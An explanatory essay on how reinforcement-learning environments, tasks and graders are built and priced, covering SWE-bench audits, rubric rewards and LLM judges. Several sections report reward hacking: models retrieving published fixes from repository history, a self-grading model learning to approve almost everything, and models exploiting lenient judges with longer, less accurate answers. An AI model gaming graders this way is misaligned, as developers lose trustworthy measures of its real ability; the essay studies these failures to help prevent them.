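Brendan Foody runs Mercor, a company that hires lawyers, bankers, doctors and other professionals to produce training data. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, a talk from the second half of 2026, he divides an environment into apps, worlds and tasks. The apps are working copies of programs such as Salesforce or Microsoft 365. A world is the material a real project would leave behind, such as messages, documents and spreadsheets. A task is a prompt with a grader. In coding, a repository frozen at one point in its history serves as both app and world. Such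 a repository is cheap to set up, so a coding environment often holds a single task, while a copied office application can support hundreds.

In one of Barber and Denain's examples, the model has to make a pivot table showing revenue by region in a copy of Excel. A pivot table is a summary that groups and totals rows. Suppose the workbook lists 4,000 sales, each with a date, a region and an amount. The training system starts a fresh copy of the application in a container, a sealed-off virtual computer, and opens the workbook. It then prompts the model to show revenue by region on a new sheet.

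*RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes a common way for the model to act in such a copy. A small server gives the model a list of commands, such as clicking at a point or typing text, carries out each command the model chooses and returns the result. The model reads the column headings, selects the data, inserts the table and reports that it has finished. The grader then opens the saved workbook and compares the table with a reference solution. The rollout scores 1 if the totals match and 0 otherwise. The system then discards the container, and the next rollout starts from the original workbook.

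That grader is harder to write than it looks. If it compares only the totals, it will pass a model that typed in the numbers, leaving a table that doesn't update when the sales change. Requiring exact cells will fail a correct table that starts two columns further right. And if forty of the sales are labeled "Nth" instead of "North", the prompt has to make clear whether to merge them, or the score will depend on the model's guess.

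### Prices

| Purchase | Price | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of a website | about \$20,000 | Kourabi and Patel |
| Faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack | about \$300,000 | Barber and Denain |
| One task, early 2026 | mostly \$200–2,000, rarely \$20,000 | Barber and Denain |
| One task, second half of 2026 | \$50–10,000, with \$2,000 as an example | Sequoia Capital |

The price of each copy is spread across many tasks. If 300 tasks use the \$300,000 copy of Slack, it adds \$1,000 to the cost of each. A \$20,000 website with 200 tasks adds \$100 per task. Each task's cost is in turn spread across many rollouts. A \$1,000 task used in five training runs, with 64 rollouts per run, costs about \$3 per rollout, roughly eighty times what DeepSeek paid for an entire R1-Zero rollout.

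Most of a task's price pays for expert time. In Foody's example, a task takes ten hours at \$150 an hour, so it costs Mercor \$1,500 before any profit. At the same rate, \$200 would pay for 80 minutes. Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that an exclusive deal costs four to five times as much as one that lets the seller supply other developers. The extra charge is about what the seller would receive from three or four more non-exclusive deals.

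Environment contracts often run to six or seven figures a quarter, according to Barber and Denain, who also cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over \$1 billion on environments in the following year. Foody says certain leading developers might buy 50,000 tasks a month from Mercor. At \$2,000 each, that would be \$100 million a month, though many may be cheaper. Inc. Russia reports that Halluminate, a nine-person startup that builds simulated finance work, claims annualised revenue of more than \$50 million. Nearly all of these figures come from companies that sell environments, and buyers have published no average price.

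### Mechanize's estimate

In August 2025, when tasks were cheaper, Mechanize argued that developers were about to pay much more. Mechanize is a startup that builds and sells coding environments. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, its founders' case for the prediction, start from what it costs to train on a task:

500,000 tokens × \$15 per million tokens × 64 rollouts = \$480

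If a developer uses the task in five runs, for research or for finished models, the computing comes to \$2,400.

The token count of 500,000 was a projection for the following summer. Erdil and colleagues put the average transcript at about 20,000 tokens on SWE-bench Verified and, in their experience, about 100,000 on the most advanced training tasks of the time. They multiplied the larger figure by five because Epoch AI had found that transcripts were growing fivefold a year. At the 2025 length of 100,000 tokens, the same calculation gives \$96 per run and \$480 for five runs, so they advised that spending much less than \$500 on a task was already inefficient.

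The \$15 is what xAI charged customers for output from its Grok 4 model. Erdil and colleagues treat it as an opportunity cost, since a processor busy with training can't serve paying customers. This is fair if the company could have sold those extra tokens at that price. Otherwise the relevant cost is that of running the processors, and a list price includes a margin on top. *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) cites data from Ramp, which tracks business spending, showing that the effective price firms paid for tokens fell 41% between March and September 2026. The price of renting processors rose that year, according to *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026), so token prices are a poor guide to the cost of the hardware.

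Erdil and colleagues took the group size of 64 from DeepSeek-R1, but this seems to be a slip, since that figure belongs to DeepSeek's earlier mathematics work and R1-Zero used 16. The estimate is sensitive to all these inputs:

| Assumptions | One run | Five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanize's own | \$480 | \$2,400 |
| 100,000 tokens per rollout | \$96 | \$480 |
| 16 rollouts | \$120 | \$600 |
| Tokens 41% cheaper | \$283 | \$1,416 |
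| 16 rollouts and tokens 41% cheaper | \$71 | \$354 |

Other changes would raise the figure. Rollouts on hard software tasks can exceed 500,000 tokens, a single run may return to the same task several times, and several agents working together on one task would use even more tokens. An estimate from a few hundred dollars to several thousand seems defensible.

### Should spending on tasks follow spending on compute?

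Erdil and colleagues argue that tasks and compute are complementary, so a shortage of one wastes much of the money spent on the other. They compare spending \$2,400 on compute for a task and \$100 on the task itself to putting cheap tires on a Ferrari. They therefore expect the two kinds of spending per task to rise in proportion.

Task quality does become more valuable as compute per task rises. Suppose a \$100 task has a 30% chance of being useless and a \$700 task has a 5% chance. With \$2,400 of compute at stake, the better task avoids an expected waste of 25% of that, or \$600, which equals the difference in price. With \$480 at stake, it avoids only \$120 and isn't worth buying. But the example justifies a task price well below the compute bill, and complementarity alone doesn't determine the ratio between them, which could be one to one or one to ten.

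Actual spending on tasks relative to computing also varies. Barber and Denain compare the \$1 billion that Anthropic had discussed spending on tasks with about \$19 billion in projected research computing at OpenAI for 2026. The comparison mixes two companies and includes computing for other purposes, but it suggests that tasks are the smaller expense at the largest developers. Foody, however, describes a Mercor experiment that trained GLM 4.7, a freely available model, on 1,800 tasks with about \$500,000 of compute, or \$278 per task. At his example price of \$2,000 per task, the tasks would have cost \$3.6 million, about seven times as much as the computing.

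Erdil and colleagues' price forecast has held up fairly well. They expected developers to pay a few thousand dollars per task for their flagship models within about a year. Foody's example price of \$2,000 is at the bottom of that forecast and was at the top of the usual range a few months earlier. These figures don't show that the average task costs \$2,000, because the two ranges come from different people describing different products, and Mercor still sells tasks for \$50.

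The founders were less accurate about how developers would get their tasks. They expected developers to move from automatically generated tasks and large pools of low-paid contractors to full-time experts who spend months on their material. The workers have become more skilled and better paid, but they are still contractors, and Mercor's worked 2.5 million hours in a single quarter. Cursor has also greatly increased its use of automatically generated tasks.

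Mechanize would profit from the future it predicted, and the essay ends by inviting readers to apply for jobs there. But investors and customers seem to value its work. *Google may spend \$1.5bn on a 35-person startup to catch up* (Dina, 2026) relays a Business Insider report that Google was negotiating a \$1.5 billion deal with the company. According to Infobae's *Google negocia un acuerdo de USD 1.500 millones con Mechanize* (2026), Google would hire some of the staff and license the technology non-exclusively. Investors had valued the whole company at \$500 million earlier in the year. The deal price would cover people as well as technology, so it is weak evidence of what a single task is worth.

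### What a faulty grader costs

The best evidence on how often graders fail comes from OpenAI's audits of two public benchmarks. Both benchmarks take their tasks from real changes to open-source software and grade solutions with the tests that programmers wrote at the time.

SWE-bench Verified is a cleaned-up set that OpenAI made in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 problems and keeping 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review, in which at least six engineers examined each of the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of these, or about 82 problems, so at least 16% of the full set was still defective after the first clean-up.

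In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One problem was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description didn't name, so a working solution that used another name failed immediately. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked things that nobody had asked for. For example, one problem was based on a change that fixed three bugs in a mathematics library, and its tests covered all three although its description included only one.

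In training, such a grader wastes computation and can also reinforce the wrong behavior. Suppose that 32 of 64 rollouts on the diagram problem produce a working solution, but only two of these happen to use the right name and pass. Under the formula that compares each rollout with its group, those two get an advantage of about +5.6. The other 30 working solutions get −0.18, the same as the 32 that don't work. The update strengthens whatever led to the name, which might be a lucky guess or a memory of the published code. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce parts of some problems or their solutions from memory.

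OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited that as well. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these to be broken, while panels of five engineers judged 249 to be broken. Any broken tasks that the filter missed would add to either count. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. A separate audit of the whole set, described in the forum thread *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. That is compatible with OpenAI's figure, which also includes tasks whose tests are too lenient.

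A lenient test lets incomplete solutions pass, and training then makes them more likely. Leaks in the environment have a similar effect. Barber and Denain's interviewees ranked resistance to reward hacking as their top quality criterion, and one described models that looked up later versions of a repository that already contained the fix. According to a second-hand account on the blog Hyrax (2026), a Cursor study found that 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successes on SWE-bench Pro involved retrieving the known fix. When Cursor closed off the repository history and restricted web access, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The model could evidently solve most of those problems without looking up the fix. During training, though, a successful lookup earns the same reward as solving the problem and may take fewer steps.

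These are benchmarks, and private training tasks may be better or worse. But developers often make training tasks in the same way, from old repository changes and their tests. If 30% of 10,000 such tasks were broken, and each task used \$2,400 of compute over its life, the broken ones would account for \$7.2 million. Careful checking is also expensive. OpenAI's first audit needed at least 828 separate reviews. If a review takes an hour at \$150, six reviews of a task cost \$900, about as much as many of the tasks themselves.

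### How builders check their work

Builders therefore try to catch most faults with fewer people. Foody describes running the model ten times on a new task, scoring each attempt with the proposed grader, and having a mix of AI agents and people check whether the scores reflect the quality of the work. For office tasks, the grader is often a rubric, a list of criteria that an answer should meet. A builder can also ask experts which of two attempts is better and check whether the rubric scores that one higher.

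The pass rate is another check. If no rollout succeeds, the task may be too hard or impossible, and the score doesn't show which. One founder told Barber and Denain that he accepts a zero pass rate only if a second expert has solved the task without seeing the answer. Several interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. At 2%, most groups of 64 rollouts still give a learning signal. One interviewee said that at around 70%, a developer might retire the task and move on to harder ones.

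None of this would have caught `get_annotation` reliably. A model that remembers the published code occasionally passes, so the task looks hard but fair. Somebody has to read the attempts marked as failed and notice that some of them work. Barber and Denain's interviewees say that experts are easier to find than people who can manage them and check their work, including whether the experts wrote the tasks themselves or had a chatbot do it.

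### Making tasks more cheaply

Old repository changes are the cheapest source of coding tasks, because the problem, the solution and the tests already exist. Kourabi and Patel describe how the SWE-rebench project automated turning these changes into tasks. The project started with 450,000 proposed changes from about 30,000 repositories and kept those that had been accepted, had a good description and altered the tests. A language model worked out how to install each project. The system then ran the tests before and after each change, and kept a task only if at least one test failed beforehand, all the failing tests passed afterwards and nothing else broke. This left 21,336 tasks, fewer than 5% of the original changes. DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model.

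The filter shows only that the tests accept the original solution, not that they accept other correct ones. The faults OpenAI's audits found were of this kind, and they arise because programmers write such tests to confirm a particular change. Automatic mining supplies plenty of realistic tasks, but judging by the two benchmarks, a sizeable minority will have bad graders unless somebody checks them further.

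Another approach is to break working software on purpose. SWE-smith, also described by Kourabi and Patel, has a model insert subtle errors, reverses old repairs, applies mechanical changes such as removing a loop, and combines several small bugs into a larger one. It keeps a bug if at least one existing test fails. The surrounding code already contains the names that the tests use, so a repair should less often depend on guessing them. Guessing is more likely to be needed with Cursor's method of deleting a whole feature, since the tests call functions that no longer exist. That may be why Cursor's model searched for a deleted function's signature. Bugs made this way may also differ from the ones people make, and Kourabi and Patel think that developers probably combine artificial bugs with mined tasks for this reason.

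Outside software, there are no existing tests to reuse, so the remaining way to save labour is to have models write the tasks and graders. Foody is sceptical. He says developers trying to improve Anthropic's Fable can't rely on it to list the criteria its own work fails to meet. It might get half of them wrong, which is too noisy to train on, though he offers that figure as an illustration rather than a measurement. He makes exceptions for some coding tasks, for training a weaker model on tasks from a stronger one, and for cyber security, where attacking and defending agents can test each other. Foody's company sells human labour, so he has reason to stress the need for it. Kourabi and Patel expect model-written rubrics to become more reliable, but found that developers still relied mostly on human-written material in early 2026.

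OpenAI's second audit is a more independent measurement of a related skill, finding faults in existing graders. The agents found 200 broken tasks and the engineers found 249, and the two agreed on the kind of fault in 74% of the tasks the agents flagged, so agents can already take over a good part of the checking. They did worst on lenient tests, which invite reward hacking. The agents identified these as the main fault in 4.1% of the benchmark, against 9.4% for the engineers. An overly strict test can be noticed when a sensible solution fails, but a lenient test shows only a pass, so someone has to think of what it should have checked.

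Copies of applications are a partial exception, because writing them is ordinary programming, which models already do a lot of. A researcher at one developer complained to Barber and Denain that everyone was letting models write buggy imitations of websites with little checking, which filled the market with useless environments. Models have become much better programmers since then. Developers can also use the original software instead of a copy. Kourabi and Patel describe the company HUD, which wraps existing software in a container so that a model can operate it, and note that Google already owns Sheets, Docs and Drive.

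Selling the same tasks to several customers lowers the price without lowering the quality. Foody says that Mercor has invested hundreds of millions of dollars in datasets that it sells to several customers, and Scale AI's sales page, *Off-the-Shelf Frontier Data*, offers ready-made environments for licence within weeks. But competitors can train on the same material, and it goes out of date. Inc. Russia reports that Halluminate's chief executive estimates environments must double in complexity every six to eight months to keep improving the best models. If he is right, few tasks will last for five runs of a flagship model, and the set-up cost will be spread over fewer runs.

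### Many kinds of work, and longer work

Office work is much more varied than competition mathematics. In simulation, the main effect of this variety is that developers have more to build, and the score for any one task takes no longer to arrive. If each task cost \$1,000, building 1,000 tasks for each of 200 occupations would cost \$200 million, which is a large sum but well within what the leading developers spend.

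The cost would be lower if practice in one kind of work helped with others. Foody reports that the 1,800 Mercor tasks raised GLM 4.7's score in corporate law from 4.7% to 26.6%, and that the model also improved on GDPval, a test of work from 44 occupations. Mercor made the law tasks and reported the result itself. Scale AI's head of product for reinforcement learning environments is more cautious. He sees proof of some carry-over but also fundamental limits (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*).

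A task's length affects its price more directly. Foody says developers mostly don't yet train agents on work that takes a person more than ten hours, but he expects them to move to tasks of 100 or even 1,000 hours. If writing and checking a task takes proportionally longer as the task gets longer, his \$1,500 of expert labour would become \$15,000 and then \$150,000. Tasks of that length would also need simulated colleagues and customers, who may not behave like real ones.

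## Medical advice and research reports graded by rubrics and models

A medical question or a request for a report on a field of research can have many good answers, unlike a pivot table, which has one correct set of totals. Two doctors may give equally sound advice in different words and with different emphasis. A program can't check such answers against a key, so somebody has to read and judge them.

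### Paying experts to read

Expert review takes a lot of labour even for a small test. *From Passive to Proactive* (2025) evaluates an AI system that interviews patients before they see a doctor. Eighteen physicians rated 20 cases each, but their 360 ratings covered only 40 cases because nine physicians rated each one.

Training needs far more scores. Suppose a training set holds 20,000 medical questions, the model answers each one 16 times, and a doctor needs five minutes to grade an answer. Grading one pass through the set would take about 26,700 hours. At \$150 an hour, the rate in Foody's example, that would cost \$4 million, or \$12.50 per score. DeepSeek paid less than four cents for an entire R1-Zero rollout. The doctor's grade is also only a proxy for whether the advice would make the patient better, which takes much longer to find out.

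Developers first reduced this cost with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people only compare answers and a learned model does the scoring. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that this still takes large numbers of comparisons and that the learned models tend to rely on superficial features such as length and formatting. Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, replaced many of the human labels with those of a language model that compares answers according to a fixed list of written principles. Because that list is the same for all questions, it can't specify what a good answer to a particular question contains, as a rubric written for that question can.

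### One rubric, two answers

One of Gunjal and colleagues' example questions is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. A standard formula multiplies his base deficit, a measure of the excess acid, by his weight and by 0.3, which gives 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 milliequivalents (mEq). But correcting the acidity too quickly is risky, so the reference answer recommends only about 150 mEq at first.

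The rubric turns this answer into seven criteria. In training, an essential criterion has a weight of 1, an important one 0.7 and an optional one 0.3, while avoiding a known pitfall counts 0.9. A language model acting as judge decides which criteria an answer meets, and the score is

r = (total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of all criteria)

Suppose one rollout applies the formula correctly and recommends the full 780 mEq. Another recommends 150 mEq and warns against rapid correction, but shows no calculation.

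| Criterion | Weight | 780 mEq answer | 150 mEq answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 1.0 | met | not met |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | not met | met |
| Explains why the first correction is partial | 0.7 | not met | met |
| Shows the calculation, then notes the safer dose | 0.7 | half met | not met |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | met | not met |
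| Says the base deficit means severe acidosis that needs caution | 0.3 | half met | not met |
| Mentions the risk of overcorrection | 0.9 | not met | met |

A strict judge gives no credit for the two half-met criteria, so the 780 mEq answer scores 1.7/5.3, or 0.32, and the 150 mEq answer scores 2.6/5.3, or 0.49. A lenient judge that gives full credit for both would raise the 780 mEq answer to 0.51. Those two small mistakes would be enough to make training favour the dangerous dose over the safe one.

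### Where the saving comes from

Rubrics can require a lot of expert work. For HealthBench, a benchmark that OpenAI released in 2025, clinicians wrote about 48,000 criteria for 5,000 medical conversations. Physicians also graded model answers so that researchers could compare automated judges' grades with the physicians'. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI-written medical summaries, reports that there are 60,896 of these physician grades, covering 29,511 answers.

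If writing and checking a criterion takes five minutes at \$150 an hour, the HealthBench criteria would cost \$600,000, or \$120 per conversation. Grading 16 answers to one question by hand would cost \$200, so a rubric used for a single pass would save less than half. Most of the saving comes from reuse. Over five passes, the model would write 80 answers to the question, which would cost \$1,000 to grade by hand, while the rubric would still cost \$120.

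The judge adds little to this cost. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists the prices of two models used as judges. GPT-4o mini cost \$0.15 per million tokens read and \$0.60 per million written, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost \$3 and \$15. If a judge reads 2,000 tokens and writes 500, one score costs 0.06 cents with GPT-4o mini and 1.35 cents with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The wait for a score also falls from hours or days to about the time a model takes to reply.

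Models can also write the rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues had GPT-4o write them for about 20,000 medical questions, averaging 7.5 criteria per question, and a similar model did the same for about 20,000 science questions. Each rubric started from a reference answer, so the method still depended on someone having answered the question well. Given those answers, extending the method from medicine to chemistry or physics took little extra labour. Covering more subjects therefore need not make this kind of reward much more expensive, though it may make errors harder to notice.

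### What training on rubrics achieves

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with 16 rollouts per question and GPT-4o mini as the judge. They compared rubrics with a simpler reward, in which the judge rates the whole answer from 1 to 10. In relative terms, the best rubric method scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench and 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. The GPQA-Diamond gain is more reassuring because that test has an answer key. GPT-4o mini judged both the training and HealthBench, so some of the HealthBench gain could come from learning that judge's preferences.

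In another experiment, they trained on 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested on 1,000 others:

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge rates the whole answer | 23.9% |
| Judge rates the answer against a reference | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model from a reference | 35.9% |

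Rubrics that a model wrote from a reference answer did at least as well as those the clinicians wrote. An expert may therefore only need to write a good answer, which is probably quicker than writing a list of criteria. The model-written rubrics also included pitfalls, which describe a model's likely mistakes, but leaving these out made no difference to the score. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that anticipating such mistakes takes human intuition and expertise.

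*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) shows that rubrics have a statistical advantage over a single overall verdict. A yes-or-no verdict from an unreliable judge can have a variance of up to 1/4. If the judge checks K items separately and its errors are independent, the variance of the average is at most 1/(4K), or about 0.03 for eight items. But partial credit also rewards answers that fail an essential requirement, such as the one with the 780 mEq dose. Splitting the verdict helps only if the reduction in noise outweighs this bias.

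Dash and colleagues measured both effects with instructions that a program can check, such as writing exactly three bullet points. When GPT-OSS-20B, an open model, judged whole answers, it approved only 48% of those that met every requirement. When it judged requirements one at a time, it recognised 87% of the requirements that were met. A model trained with this judge scored 84.2% on IFEval, a test of such instructions, when the judge used checklists and 80.8% when it gave overall verdicts. With the larger GPT-OSS-120B as judge, the scores were 85.0% with checklists and 85.6% with overall verdicts. Checklists therefore seem to help mainly when the judge is weak, at least for tasks where the prompt states all the requirements.

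### Using the probability of a reference answer

If a good reference answer exists, a developer can do without a judge altogether. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, reward a model's reasoning for making the reference answer more probable. The model writes its reasoning and an answer. Training then replaces that answer with the reference and reads off the probability that the model gives each of its tokens. The reward is

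r = (mean probability of the reference tokens after the reasoning) − (the same mean without any reasoning)

with negative values set to zero. If the mean is 0.55 after the reasoning and 0.30 without it, the reward is 0.25. The subtraction removes the credit for answers that are easy to guess from the question.

The mean of the token probabilities is much less sensitive than their product to a small change in one unlikely token. If the three tokens of an answer have probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, their product is 0.0063 and their mean is 0.54. If the first probability rises to 0.05, perhaps because a synonym has become a little less likely, the product grows fivefold but the mean rises only to 0.55. When Yu and colleagues switched from the mean to a measure based on the product, the trained model's score on TheoremQA, a set of science problems, fell from 55.4% to 33.5%.

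In the main experiment, Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 77,000 non-mathematical questions, and its average over seven benchmarks rose from 40.9 to 53.6. Training with hand-written checking rules reached 52.6, and General Reasoner, which uses a separately trained grading model, reached 52.0. They also used human labels of right and wrong answers to measure how often each reward ranked a right answer above a wrong one. For general questions, the rules did so about 61% of the time and the grading model 69%. The probability reward did considerably better than both, apparently because the others rejected correct answers that were worded unexpectedly.

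Xiao, Xu and Cao (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward*, use the same probabilities to score the answer instead of the reasoning. Their idea is that two answers probably mean the same thing if the same lines of reasoning lead to both. For a question with reference answer a*, the model samples several lines of reasoning s₁, s₂ and so on. The reward for an answer a is

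R(a) = Σⱼ P(a | sⱼ) · P(a* | sⱼ) / Σⱼ P(a | sⱼ)

The reward for an answer a is the average probability of the reference answer across several lines of reasoning, each weighted by the probability it gives a. Suppose the question is whether quantum physics is deterministic, the reference is "No", and three lines of reasoning give "No" probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1. If they give the answer "Quantum physics is not deterministic" probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.01, its reward is 0.391/0.71, or 0.55. If they give "Yes" probabilities of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.5, its reward is 0.12. An exact-match program would score both answers zero.

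Xiao and colleagues prove that this reward has the same average over the model's own answers as the reward from exact matching, so it spreads the same amount of credit over more answers, including some wrong ones. For a counting problem whose answer is 14, a response of 14 earned 0.752 and a response of 13 earned 0.313. Credit for wrong answers may help a model learn arithmetic, but it would be less desirable for drug doses.

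They trained Qwen3-4B, which starts at an average of 30.8 over six benchmarks, on 50,000 general questions with four processors:

| Reward | Average score | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 46.5 | 45.2 |
| Hand-written rules | 47.6 | 54.7 |
| Trained grading model | 47.7 | 57.5 |
| Conditional expectation, 4 lines of reasoning | 48.0 | 55.6 |
| Conditional expectation, 16 lines of reasoning | 48.7 | 67.4 |

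Doing without an outside grader still takes computing. The 16-line version used 89 more processor-hours than exact matching, or about \$180 at \$2 each.

Both methods need a reference answer for every question, and their test questions mostly have short answers. Applying them to research reports would be much harder. After the first few hundred words of a reference report, the model can use that text to predict much of the rest, so the probabilities are likely a poor measure of the reasoning. A good report with a different structure would also make the reference's wording unlikely.

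### A model that grades itself

Soft-SVeRL, the self-grading method that gives Dash and colleagues' paper its name, needs no reference answer. It turns each prompt into a checklist, and the model in training judges its own answers against it. If an answer passes a share s of the items, the reward is

R = 1 if s = 1, and β · s otherwise

where β sets how much partial credit an incomplete answer can earn.

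A model that grades its own answers can raise its reward either by writing better answers or by grading them more leniently. Both changes affect the same weights, and nothing in ordinary training favours the better answers. When Dash and colleagues tried self-grading without safeguards, the model learned to approve almost everything, and its IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 updates.

Three changes made self-grading stable. The model votes on each item up to eight times, which reduces noise. It also trains as a judge on examples with known labels and on its own recent answers where the votes were clear. Finally, a penalty discourages "yes" votes on doubtful items in answers that failed overall. With these changes, the score rose to 77.0% after 100 updates. Training with separate judges had raised the same model's score to 84–85%, but over 500 updates, so the comparison is not quite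 fair to self-grading.

Soft-SVeRL still needs labelled examples for the judging, and a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, wrote its checklists. In 200-update runs with GPT-OSS-20B as a separate judge, the trained model scored 82.4% with DeepSeek-R1's checklists and 75.1% with checklists written by the starting model. Self-grading therefore removes the separate judge, which costs a fraction of a cent or a few cents per score, but still relies on outside knowledge for the labels and checklists. It makes most sense for a developer with no better judge available.

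### How often judges are wrong

Disagreement among doctors limits how well any judge can do, but doctors disagree less on narrow questions. In *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026), raters ranked consultations more consistently when using criteria written for the specific case than when using several broad ratings of quality.

Researchers usually measure a judge's agreement with experts using macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising criteria that an answer meets and those it doesn't. Perfect agreement scores 1, and guessing scores about 0.5 if half the criteria are met. On HealthBench, *Does the Citation Matter?* measured 0.707 for GPT-4.1. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, a judge model scored 0.844 against a group of 90 physicians and 0.808 against another of 45, with 82,500 decisions from each group. Scores on different benchmarks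 aren't directly comparable, but the better judges seem to agree with doctors about as well as doctors agree with each other.

Cheap judges are much less reliable. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared several with the majority vote of three leading models. On medical answers, GPT-OSS-120B wrongly gave credit in 4.8% of its verdicts, GPT-4o mini in 10.3% and the small Qwen3-30B-A3B in 37.1%. On science answers, GPT-4o mini's rate was 19.8%.

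Those figures describe answers from a model that hasn't trained against the judge. They are a poor guide to what happens once it has.

### How training finds the errors

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits a judge's score into three parts:

score = true quality + bias + random noise

Random noise in a judge's scores averages out over many rollouts, but bias doesn't. Suppose a judge gives slightly higher scores to answers that open with a neat bulleted summary, whatever the summary contains. In each group of rollouts, those answers score a little above average, so training makes them more common. Adding a summary raises the score on nearly every question, while a real improvement in medical knowledge may help with only a few. Eventually the model changes its answers in ways that raise the judge's scores but make the content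 worse, which researchers call over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues showed in 2023 that as training against a learned reward model continues, true quality rises, peaks and then declines.

Yang and colleagues found the same pattern with rubrics. They trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 updates, they had both GPT-4o mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade its answers to a difficult part of HealthBench. Both scores rose at first, but around update 240 the score from Claude peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while the score from GPT-4o mini climbed to 72%. A similar run on science questions did worse. The stronger judge's score on ResearchQA, a benchmark of research questions from many academic fields, fell from 67.5% to about 46% by update 600.

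Claude can also be wrong, but a constant bias in either judge would only shift that judge's curve up or down, and couldn't make one curve fall while the other rises. A bias that grew as the answers changed could do that, so Yang and colleagues also examined the answers, which had become more uniform and more like templates.

Mahmoud and colleagues measured how much of a model's apparent progress comes from exploiting the judge's mistakes. At regular intervals during training, they took the criteria that the judge had newly started to credit and calculated the share that all three leading models rejected. With GPT-4o mini as the medical judge, this share rose from 39% early in training to 65% by the end. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

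In 36% of the 53,447 mistakes, the judge gave credit for a whole criterion when the answer met only part of it, as the lenient judge did in the bicarbonate example. In 35%, it gave credit for something the answer only implied, and in the rest it accepted a related idea or a mention of the right topic. The weaker judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the stronger one, but the proportion of each type was nearly the same.

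### When the rubric is the problem

A judge can apply a rubric correctly and still reward a worse answer if the rubric leaves something out. Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers from the model trained with the stronger medical judge with its answers from before training. The three leading models chose the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they judged with the rubric, but chose the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they judged without it.

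On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. Its answers became longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. The rubrics probably encouraged this, since 90% of their weight went to things an answer should contain and less than 9% to things it should avoid or get right. Rubric writers can easily list the facts that belong in an answer, but they can't list every way it could be wrong or tedious.

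This casts some doubt on the gains that Gunjal and colleagues reported. HealthBench also gives about three-quarters of its weight to things an answer should contain, so a model can raise its score partly by writing more. The gain on multiple-choice questions, which doesn't have this weakness, was much smaller. However, Mahmoud and colleagues' preferred measure of quality itself relies on judgments by three models. They also ran each configuration only once, on small models, so the exact size of the decline may differ in other runs or with larger models.

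### What the remedies achieve and cost

A better judge helps most with errors in grading. At an estimated 1.35 cents per score, a strong judge for a run as large as R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts would cost about \$72,000, compared with \$202,000 for the training itself. A large developer can afford that. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs, the better judge also cut the loss in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95. But these experiments train small models, for which better judges are easy to find, while a developer training the strongest model available has no stronger model to grade it with.

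Using three strong judges together would cost about \$215,000 for the same run, roughly doubling the bill. *RubricArmor* (2026) lists combining several reward models among the common defences against over-optimisation. But voting removes only the errors that judges make independently, and weak and strong judges show a similar pattern of mistakes, which suggests that many of their errors are shared. Mahmoud and colleagues used their panel of three judges only to test models, not to train them.

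A cheaper method is to make the rubric less predictable. Yang and colleagues drop a random 30–50% of the criteria at each update, using the same selection for all rollouts of a question so that their scores remain comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion is then not rewarded every time. If three criteria repeat the same requirement, dropping half the rubric at random removes all three only about one time in eight, so a variant drops similar criteria together.

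Dropping half the criteria adds no calls to the judge. It raised the stronger judge's average score over the last third of training by 2 points on the medical test and 7 on the science test. It delayed the damage but didn't prevent it, since the science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without the method. The peak score hardly changed, so a developer who could recognise the peak and stop training there would gain nearly as much.

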